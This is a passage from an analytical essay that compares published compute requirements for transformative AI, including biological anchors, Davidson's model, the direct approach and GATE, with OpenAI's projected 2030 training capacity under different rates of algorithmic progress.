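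Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the lifetime and evolution anchors, whose totals come almost entirely from biology. It is weaker against the three neural-network anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight, because they take mainly the model's size from biology. But there is little reason beyond the brain's example to think that a transformative model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. If a model a tenth as large were enough, the compute requirement would fall by nearly two orders of magnitude.

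So the anchors work better as upper limits than as lower ones. Evolution shows that a very wasteful process can produce human intelligence, but nothing in biology shows that a less wasteful one would still need 10³⁰ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten notes that the new design Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared by February 2026, and most progress had come from making the existing approach larger and more efficient. That supports Cotra's decision to forecast with compute, but it doesn't confirm her estimate of how much is needed. Alexander also remarks that the anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go, though this is only an impression.

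### The gap at 2020 methods

A central estimate for OpenAI's largest training run in 2030 is 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹. The table compares the central figure with the median of each anchor and does not account for any improvements in methods since 2020.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Shortfall of the 2030 run (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | None: the run is 8 times larger |
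| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 2.1 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 4.6 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 5.6 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 9.1 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 12.1 |

Using either end of OpenAI's range changes each shortfall by only about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Even if OpenAI devoted all 30 gigawatts to one run for 150 days, it would fall short of the short-horizon median by more than a factor of ten. Counting only 16-bit operations cuts the run's compute to about a quarter and increases every shortfall by 0.6 orders of magnitude.

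The lifetime anchor is the only one whose median OpenAI would reach, and it has become less believable since 2020. OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, with much better methods than existed in 2020, and the world economy isn't about to double in two and a half years. Cotra's market argument now counts against requirements that still looked possible when she made it. Training with 10²⁸ FLOP and 2020 methods no longer looks like a promising estimate of what is needed, though there may be a delay between training a transformative model and seeing its effects.

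The short-horizon anchor has a wide range. With a horizon of one second, Cotra's formula implies that 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP could train a model with about 27 trillion parameters. That model would do roughly 8.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second, close to Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. So OpenAI could train a brain-sized model in 2030 even with 2020 methods, if very short horizons were enough. That model would still fall short of Cotra's requirement, because she wanted one about ten times that size and thought it would probably need longer horizons.

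The dates in Cotra's 2020 forecast allow a rough estimate of how likely such a run would be to suffice. She assumed spending and prices that allow a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2031. After 11 years of progress at 30 percent a year, that run would be equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, so about a tenth of her distribution of compute requirements must lie below that level. By her estimates, OpenAI's planned capacity would therefore have somewhat less than a one-in-ten chance of being enough if methods had not improved for a decade.

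## What do other compute-based estimates require?

Three estimates published since 2023 are at least as high as Cotra's, with central requirements between 10³⁵ and 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is more than a million times OpenAI's likely largest training run in 2030, about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two start from Cotra's distribution and the third is an upper limit. A much lower estimate of 10³² FLOP for automating a fifth of cognitive work may matter more for OpenAI's plans.

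### Automating a fifth of the work, or all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, puts the training compute for AI capable of all cognitive work at about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. He means that researchers in 2020 could have trained such a system if they had been given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

The figure comes from Cotra's distribution, raised by an order of magnitude because the target is harder. His worked scenarios run from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP. Since some people expect a much lower requirement, he also ran his model with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, which moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033.

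He estimates that automating a fifth of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP, again with 2020 methods. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. About half of the world's $100 trillion GDP pays for labour, so AI that did a fifth of that work could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

The gap of four orders of magnitude between 10³² and 10³⁶ is a compromise between several rough comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, which would be a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10 percent larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a very speculative extrapolation gives about 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger. A model ten times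 larger might need 100 times as much training compute, or two orders of magnitude. But if a fifth of tasks can be learned from feedback within seconds and the rest need feedback over months, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

The brain comparison seems the least useful of these. AI can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. This favours a wide gap, because AI may be able to do a fifth of the work long before it resembles a slightly less able person.

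The gap matters because partial automation could start the feedback loop in AI research. When AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the others. In Davidson's model, this multiplies annual research output by at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the multiplier is up to 1/(1 − x)³, using his best guess for how much the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Automating a fifth of research tasks would multiply output by 1.25 to 2, and automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8.

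Davidson thinks AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it might do 40 percent of those in AI research, which would multiply the research work done by 1.7 to 4.6. In his simulations, this help cuts the time from partial to full automation by a factor of about 2.5. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between the requirements for partial and full automation brings full automation forward, because AI starts helping earlier.

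With 2020 methods, OpenAI's 2030 training run would fall about seven orders of magnitude short of the compute Davidson estimates AI would need to do all cognitive work, but only about three short of what it would need to do a fifth of that work. Reaching the lower requirement would not by itself produce transformative AI, but it could make progress toward the higher one much faster than a simple extrapolation of chips and spending would suggest.

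Davidson's model leaves out data and any delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work. He acknowledges this and expects the transition to take about 30 percent longer than his simulations indicate. But he expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, the fields that matter most for the feedback loop, because AI there doesn't deal with the public and so faces fewer regulations and less distrust from customers.

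### How long can a model pass for a person?

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from experiments with language models rather than from the brain. Its target is a model whose writing an expert judge can't distinguish from a human expert's over a long stretch of text. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. Epoch AI, where they developed the method, calls it the direct approach.

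The calculation begins with a model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually follows. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

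The excess above E measures how far the model's probabilities still differ from those of human writing. It is also roughly how much evidence each token gives to an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. Suppose this judge starts at even odds and reads until 90 percent sure. Allowing for the one time in ten that the judge settles on the wrong answer, this takes about 1.76 units of evidence on average, so:

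Tokens needed by an ideal judge ≈ 1.76 / excess loss

With an excess loss of 0.01, an ideal judge would need about 176 tokens. A real judge misses most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor. They put it between about 10 and 290, with a middle value of 53. (These and the next range run from the 15th to the 85th percentile of their estimates.)

Epoch AI's staff also had to choose how long the model must go undetected. They use chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program can get through almost any game undetected, because most games are shorter than that, so it must play at about grandmaster level. For transformative AI, they guessed a length between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long scientific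 paper.

A human judge who needs 21,000 tokens corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 400, which means an excess loss of about 0.0045. Barnett and Besiroglu convert this loss to compute with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. For C FLOP split optimally between parameters and data, the law gives an excess loss of about 814 × (C/6)^−0.154. Solving for C gives roughly 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods. Combining the two ranges gives 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP.

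The range is wide because the last step magnifies every error. A model needs about three million times as much computation to go unidentified through ten times as much text. By the same formula, a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would produce a model that a typical judge could identify after about 2,400 tokens, or 1,800 words. The central target is about nine times that length, and reaching it with 2022 methods would take over a million times as much computation.

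About a fifth of the distribution lies below OpenAI's 2030 run, but about two thirds of that fifth lies below the amount of computation OpenAI probably used for GPT-6 Astra, which hasn't transformed the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu faced the same problem with the models of 2023. They reduced the probability that the requirement was at or just above the largest run up to then, because if a model trained with one amount of computation isn't transformative, a model trained with slightly more is less likely to be.

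The true requirement could be far lower than 10³⁵, since a model can be competent without being a good imitator. For example, a program can play Go very well in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. The requirement could also be higher, because 21,000 convincing tokens may not be enough. A scientist's work over a year depends on experiments and corrections that never appear in the finished paper, so a model could learn to write such papers without being able to do the work. The figure is therefore an upper limit only if long, coherent text is a good substitute for the work itself.

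Many forecasters probably don't accept the Direct Approach's results. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the method with the views of participants in the XPT, a forecasting tournament. Even with the participants' expectations for investment and algorithmic progress, the method implies transformative AI by 2070, but they gave that outcome a probability below 20 percent.

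Barnett and Besiroglu reply that their method can at least be tested. To measure the slowdown factor, volunteers could reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person had written it. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go and compare the predicted computation with what developers used. Either experiment could narrow the range by several orders of magnitude, but the choice of 21,000 tokens would remain largely a guess.

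### Epoch AI's economic model

*GATE* (2025) is an Epoch AI model of how AI and the economy would affect each other. Its default requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ (about 3 × 10³⁶) FLOP to train AI that can do essentially all the tasks in the economy, including physical ones. Users can change this to any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

Epoch AI took these figures from Cotra's distribution, but GATE's default is more than 30 times her median. The default also assumes methods from early 2025 rather than 2020. Epoch AI has estimated that methods improve threefold each year, which compounds to a factor of about 240 over those five years, so the default corresponds to nearly 10³⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The harder target could justify part of the difference, but Epoch AI gives no separate calculation for physical work.

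GATE is more useful for estimating the effects of compute below the full requirement. It starts with 10 percent of tasks automated, and by default that share begins to rise at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute after that automates another 15 percent of tasks. Epoch AI chose the 3 × 10³⁰ threshold by assuming that a decade of growth in training compute from 2025 would bring substantial automation. With 2025 methods, OpenAI's 2030 run would be about 40 times too small to reach that threshold.

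A model can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computation to perform each task, known as inference. GATE allows up to 100,000 times as much inference per task, which is equivalent to about 300 times as much training computation. With that allowance, OpenAI's run could automate nearly a quarter of tasks. But the hardest of those would cost up to 100,000 times as much to run as they would with a large enough model, so automating them would often not be worthwhile.

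The defaults also limit future software gains to a factor of 10,000, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative. Even with all those gains, full automation would take about 3 × 10³² FLOP of actual computation, some 4,000 times OpenAI's 2030 run. GATE works out the economic consequences of whatever requirement the user chooses and offers no new evidence for the requirement itself, so someone who thinks Cotra's distribution is too high can reasonably reject this result.

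### The estimates side by side

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 seldom state a FLOP requirement for transformative AI. Many instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an informal analysis, finds that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with tasks about five times as long. On that trend, the model from OpenAI's 2030 run would complete tasks about 17 times as long as Astra's. But newer models also use better methods, which account for some of the increase that the trend attributes to compute. The trend also doesn't show how long a task AI must be able to complete to be transformative.

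The table compares the requirements with a 2030 run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The shortfalls don't account for improvements in methods after the reference year, which would matter more in rows with an earlier reference year.

| Estimate | What the AI can do | Central FLOP | Range | Methods of | Shortfall (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transform the economy | Just under 10³⁵ | 10²⁸–10⁴¹ (medians of the anchors) | 2020 | 6 |
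| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ | 10³³–10³⁹ (scenarios) | 2020 | 7.1 |
| Davidson, lower alternative | All cognitive tasks | 10³¹ | Not stated | 2020 | 2.1 |
| Davidson | A fifth of cognitive tasks | 10³² | 10²⁸–10³⁵ (from the gap) | 2020 | 3.1 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Pass for an expert over long texts | 10³⁵ (upper limit) | 10²⁸–10⁴² | 2022 | 6.1 |
| *GATE* | All tasks in the economy | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³³–10⁴¹ | 2025 | 7.6 |

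Only the direct approach is independent of Cotra's distribution. Slightly different guesses could have moved its central figure several orders of magnitude up or down, so it is probably close to her median by coincidence. Astral Codex Ten says of her anchors that there was no obvious way to know how much computation was needed, only some intuitively compelling guesses.

### Why a single threshold can mislead

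It is hard to name a single compute requirement because developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Davidson thinks that giving models more inference compute could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, perhaps more. But he imagines a world with enough compute for a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP. That much compute could run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting model. At his figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, OpenAI's entire 15-gigawatt fleet in 2030 could run about 2.5 million copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference compute to make up for a training run ten times too small, the fleet could run only 25,000.

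That might be enough to transform AI research, where Davidson counts tens of thousands of people, but it would add little to a global workforce of 3.6 billion. Better methods would allow more copies, and other companies have chips, but a successful training run at OpenAI wouldn't immediately supply enough labour to transform the economy.

Building more data centres also wouldn't be enough to meet the largest requirements. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that delays from sequential training steps would cap runs on current hardware at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Another estimate, which GATE cites, has the limits becoming severe somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, a range that includes OpenAI's 2030 run. Unless developers find a way around the delays, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP could therefore be met only in effective compute, most of which would have to come from better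 methods.

GATE's measure of effective compute does not distinguish improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from improvements that make new abilities possible. Suppose that most jobs require workers to keep learning from colleagues and mistakes for months, and that current models can't do this. A larger training run of the same design might then produce a better-informed model that still couldn't do those jobs, while a modest change in design might achieve more than a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

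Data could be the limit instead, especially for physical work, because robots have to gather much of their experience by handling real objects, while text is easy to copy. GATE leaves out data and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, although AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world. Davidson allows for a shortage of machines and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional physical capital would raise GDP about sixfold. At the pace that defines transformative AI, GDP would reach that level in about six and a half years. Further growth would depend on how quickly people and AI could build factories and robots.

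Some researchers who know the compute estimates well still expect transformative AI to take decades. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, gives a median of about 20 years until full automation of remote work. He expects AI agents to struggle with abilities that people find easy, and he doubts that AI could set off an explosion of progress by improving software alone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his rough median for when US economic growth will exceed 5 percent a year. That is a decade or more after his median for remote work, and 5 percent is still far below the roughly 32 percent a year that Cotra's definition implies.

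In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Cotra and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's median for automating 99 percent of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question. Erdil's views have since moved closer to those of people who expect faster progress.

These objections are strongest against using a FLOP threshold to predict when the whole economy will change. They are weaker for AI research, because it needs few robots and comparatively few copies of a model, and AI companies can reorganise it without waiting for customers. For judging OpenAI's 2030 capacity, it matters less whether the eventual requirement is 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ FLOP than whether enough computation would automate AI research and whether that would start the feedback loop that Erdil doubts.

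## Does algorithmic progress close the gap?

With 2020 methods, OpenAI's largest training run of 2030 would fall about six orders of magnitude short of Cotra's median requirement. To close that gap, training would have to become about four times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2030. Published estimates of the actual improvement range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest estimates measure how fast developers catch up with an existing model, which is easier than building the first model of its kind.

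### Moving a requirement to another year

If methods improve by the same factor every year, converting a requirement takes one division:

Requirement in 2030 = original requirement / (yearly gain)ⁿ, where n is the number of years between the original methods and 2030

If the compute needed halves every two and a half years, roughly as Cotra assumed, a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods falls to about 6 × 10³² FLOP by 2030. If methods instead improve threefold a year, the requirement falls by a factor of 59,000 over those ten years, to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 60 million, to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

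OpenAI's largest training run in 2030 should be between 3 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The same original compute requirement ends up thousands of times larger than that run, about the same size, or hundreds of times smaller, depending only on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The division assumes that progress stays steady for a decade, that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one, and that the rate is the same for every ability, including those no model has yet. Every published rate comes from abilities that models already have, because nobody can measure progress on an ability that doesn't exist.

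### The measured rates

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They fitted a scaling law in which each year of progress acted like a fixed percentage increase in both model size and training data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

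That is 2.7 times a year. Rounding it to 3 would nearly triple the ten-year gain, from 20,000-fold to 59,000-fold. The study also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly wrong. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. The study leaves out post-training as well.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold a year by a different method. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To separate better methods from bigger runs, they assumed:

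C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

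The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the successive records for the least training compute used to reach that score. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. The author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

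The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments on the full post claimed that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, but agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catching up.

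Several other estimates are closer to the bottom of the range. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, which works out to about 3.4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI derives 2 to 5 times a year from OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard exam. Its best guess including post-training is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

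In August 2026, *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still cited a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. Compounded over a decade, the two ends of that range differ by 13 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's rate is well below all of these central estimates. Halving every two and a half years is a gain of about 32 percent a year, or 16-fold in a decade. Her rate is also slower than the progress in two examples she cited: the 44-fold saving on an image classifier and, according to Astral Codex Ten, software for a class of planning problems that had halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years.

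The image-classifier figure also depended on a low performance threshold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models could reach such a threshold with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. At a high threshold, they seem to account for nearly all the progress. A later study of image classifiers found algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from that rate and lets users scale it up or down, since progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than in computer vision.

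### Why catching up is easier

Once one company has built a model, others know that it can be done and often roughly how. They can also train a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Measured as algorithmic progress, that is a gain of more than 30-fold, but this figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which the smaller one could not have existed.

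OpenAI can't distil a transformative model before someone has trained one. It can use its current models to write training data, and may gain a lot from that, but the leading developer can't save compute by copying a better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. MIRI's analysis includes them, which is sensible because it is about how soon other developers could reproduce a dangerous ability.

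The results of Mertens and colleagues fit this explanation. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a low score on their exam fell 50-fold in about two years, or 8,000-fold including small developers. But growth in training compute was enough to account for all of the improvement in the best score. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for abilities that models already had, but did far less to produce new ones.

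Reasoning models complicate the comparison too, because they use more computation to answer each question. MIRI's post compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers, so part of the saving in training was offset by heavier inference. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks or trained them on leaked questions.

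### Better data

Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch thinks better data explains a large part of the gain, an argument it credits to Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

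Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the effect of updating the model design, from GPT-2's to that of the recent open model OLMo-2, with the effect of updating the training data, from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one. The old dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new one draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick the text that most improves a model. The data accounted for most of the improvement.

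Training data might keep improving without larger training runs, which would help OpenAI. But developers improve data by targeting tasks they can already describe and check. If transformative AI needs skills that take months to show results, such as running a research programme, suitable data will be much harder to produce than maths problems. I therefore expect slower progress on those skills than on the benchmarks, though nobody has measured how much slower.

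### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced compute needs by less than a factor of 10. When they added published figures for innovations they hadn't tested, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

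Most of the rest came from the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. It replaced LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and made up most language models before 2017. In the experiments, its advantage was 7.9-fold for a weak model and 29-fold for a somewhat better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives about 350-fold. With the other improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

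Cotra's estimate assumes 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore can't reduce her compute requirement, however large it becomes at 10²⁹ FLOP. Without that advantage, only about a tenfold gain in efficiency remains by 2023, of which 3.7-fold came from a better balance between model size and data and 2.6-fold from everything else. Even if the whole gain came after 2020, efficiency would have improved about 2.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give another example of how measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of recent models appears to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

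The 2.2 figure is not conclusive, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that. The experiments also omit most of the gain from data and all of the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models.

If efficiency gains do depend on scale, they will slow when training runs grow more slowly. The compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. OpenAI's largest training run would grow about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and the central estimate for 2030. If the threefold yearly efficiency gain came entirely from growing compute, it would fall to about 2.2-fold a year over those four years.

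*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality beyond the level of compute adds nothing. In that case, even a sudden large improvement in methods beyond that level would not raise capability until more data centres were built. OpenAI's buildout would then help both by supplying more FLOP and by making better methods usable.

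### Does finding better methods take compute?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of the direct approach) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. But researchers could have developed half of the 36 on eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2.

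Counting innovations probably understates the importance of compute. In the work of Gundlach and colleagues, a few changes account for most of the algorithmic gain, and those changes look modest in small experiments. A researcher without a large cluster might therefore discard an innovation as important as the Transformer.

OpenAI is unlikely to be short of experiment compute by this measure. If the compute needed for experiments doubled every year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, it would grow 32-fold. In the middle case of 15 gigawatts, OpenAI's fleet would grow from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to about 42 million, or 24-fold. Experiment compute could nearly keep up with the need without taking a much larger share of the chips, as long as inference doesn't take up too many of them.

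AI systems could also speed up the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the research that a given stock of chips can do. The central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold of 1, and acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The pace of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The model excludes limits on training and experiment compute, so the true chance of acceleration is probably lower.

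### The requirements restated for 2030

The table applies three rates of algorithmic progress to the central figure of each published requirement. "Short" means the requirement is above OpenAI's range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, "matches" means it is within that range, and "exceeds" means OpenAI's run would be larger than required. The last column gives the yearly gain at which a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be exactly enough.

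| Requirement | Original FLOP (methods of) | Halving every 2.5 years | 3× a year | 6× a year | Yearly gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 10²⁸ (2020) | 6 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 1.7 × 10²³, exceeds | 1.7 × 10²⁰, exceeds | None |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³¹ (2020) | 6 × 10²⁹, short | 1.7 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 1.7 × 10²³, exceeds | 1.6× |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks, lower alternative | 10³¹ (2020) | 6 × 10²⁹, short | 1.7 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 1.7 × 10²³, exceeds | 1.6× |
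| Davidson, a fifth of cognitive tasks | 10³² (2020) | 6 × 10³⁰, short | 1.7 × 10²⁷, exceeds | 1.7 × 10²⁴, exceeds | 2.0× |
| *GATE*, automation begins to spread | 3 × 10³⁰ (2025) | 8 × 10²⁹, short | 1.2 × 10²⁸, exceeds | 4 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 2.1× |
| Cotra, genome | 3 × 10³³ (2020) | 2 × 10³², short | 5 × 10²⁸, matches | 5 × 10²⁵, exceeds | 2.9× |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ (2020) | 2 × 10³³, short | 5 × 10²⁹, short | 5 × 10²⁶, exceeds | 3.6× |
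| Cotra, overall median | Just under 10³⁵ (2020) | 6 × 10³³, short | 1.7 × 10³⁰, short | 1.7 × 10²⁷, exceeds | 4.1× |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ (2020) | 6 × 10³⁴, short | 1.7 × 10³¹, short | 1.7 × 10²⁸, exceeds | 5.1× |
| Barnett and Besiroglu (upper limit) | 10³⁵ (2022) | 1.1 × 10³⁴, short | 1.5 × 10³¹, short | 6 × 10²⁸, matches | 5.8× |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10³⁸ (2020) | 6 × 10³⁶, short | 1.7 × 10³³, short | 1.7 × 10³⁰, short | 8.1× |
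| Cotra, evolution | 10⁴¹ (2020) | 6 × 10³⁹, short | 1.7 × 10³⁶, short | 1.7 × 10³³, short | 16× |
| *GATE*, all tasks in the economy | 3 × 10³⁶ (2025) | 8 × 10³⁵, short | 1.2 × 10³⁴, short | 4 × 10³², short | 33× |

At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, OpenAI's plan reaches only the lifetime anchor, which she gave a weight of 5 percent. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the plan also reaches the short-horizon and genome anchors, which brings the combined weight to 35 percent, but it falls short of her overall median by a factor of about 20. At sixfold a year, it passes the medium-horizon anchor and the overall median, and meets Davidson's requirement for all cognitive work. Only the long-horizon and evolution anchors and full automation in *GATE* remain out of reach.

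The result depends on the assumed yearly rate of algorithmic progress towards abilities that no model yet has, far more than on the number of gigawatts. Raising that rate from 3x to 3.2x a year for ten years would nearly halve the compute needed, which would help almost as much as doubling OpenAI's capacity from 15 gigawatts to 30.

I guess the rate is between twofold and sixfold a year. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, and reasoning models have since added a one-time gain of roughly tenfold. Including that gain would reduce Cotra's median to about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just inside OpenAI's range. But if progress is threefold a year until 2026 and then slows to 2.2-fold as training runs grow more slowly, the median falls only to about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP before counting the gain from reasoning, which is more than 70 times the compute of the OpenAI run. OpenAI's planned compute is therefore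 in the region of Cotra's median, but could easily miss it by one or two orders of magnitude.

A shortfall of that size would mean a delay of a few years at most if growth continued. If methods improve threefold and training runs grow 2.7-fold each year, effective compute grows about eightfold a year, which would close the 20-fold gap in about a year and a half. That would require OpenAI to keep expanding after 2030.

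### Which requirements should models have met already?

The fastest rates have consequences for 2026 as well as 2030. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra with about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a lower figure for the largest runs, 3 × 10²⁶, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that they have likely exceeded 10²⁶. The next table converts Astra's training compute to its equivalent with 2020 methods, assuming six years of progress at different rates.

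| Yearly gain since 2020 | Astra's compute at 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirements already met |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 6× | 7 × 10³¹ | Also short horizon and Davidson's lower alternative |
| 10× | 1.4 × 10³³ | Also a fifth of cognitive tasks |
| 20× | 9 × 10³⁴ | Also genome, medium horizon and, roughly, Cotra's overall median |
| 60× | 7 × 10³⁷ | Also Davidson's main figure for all cognitive tasks |

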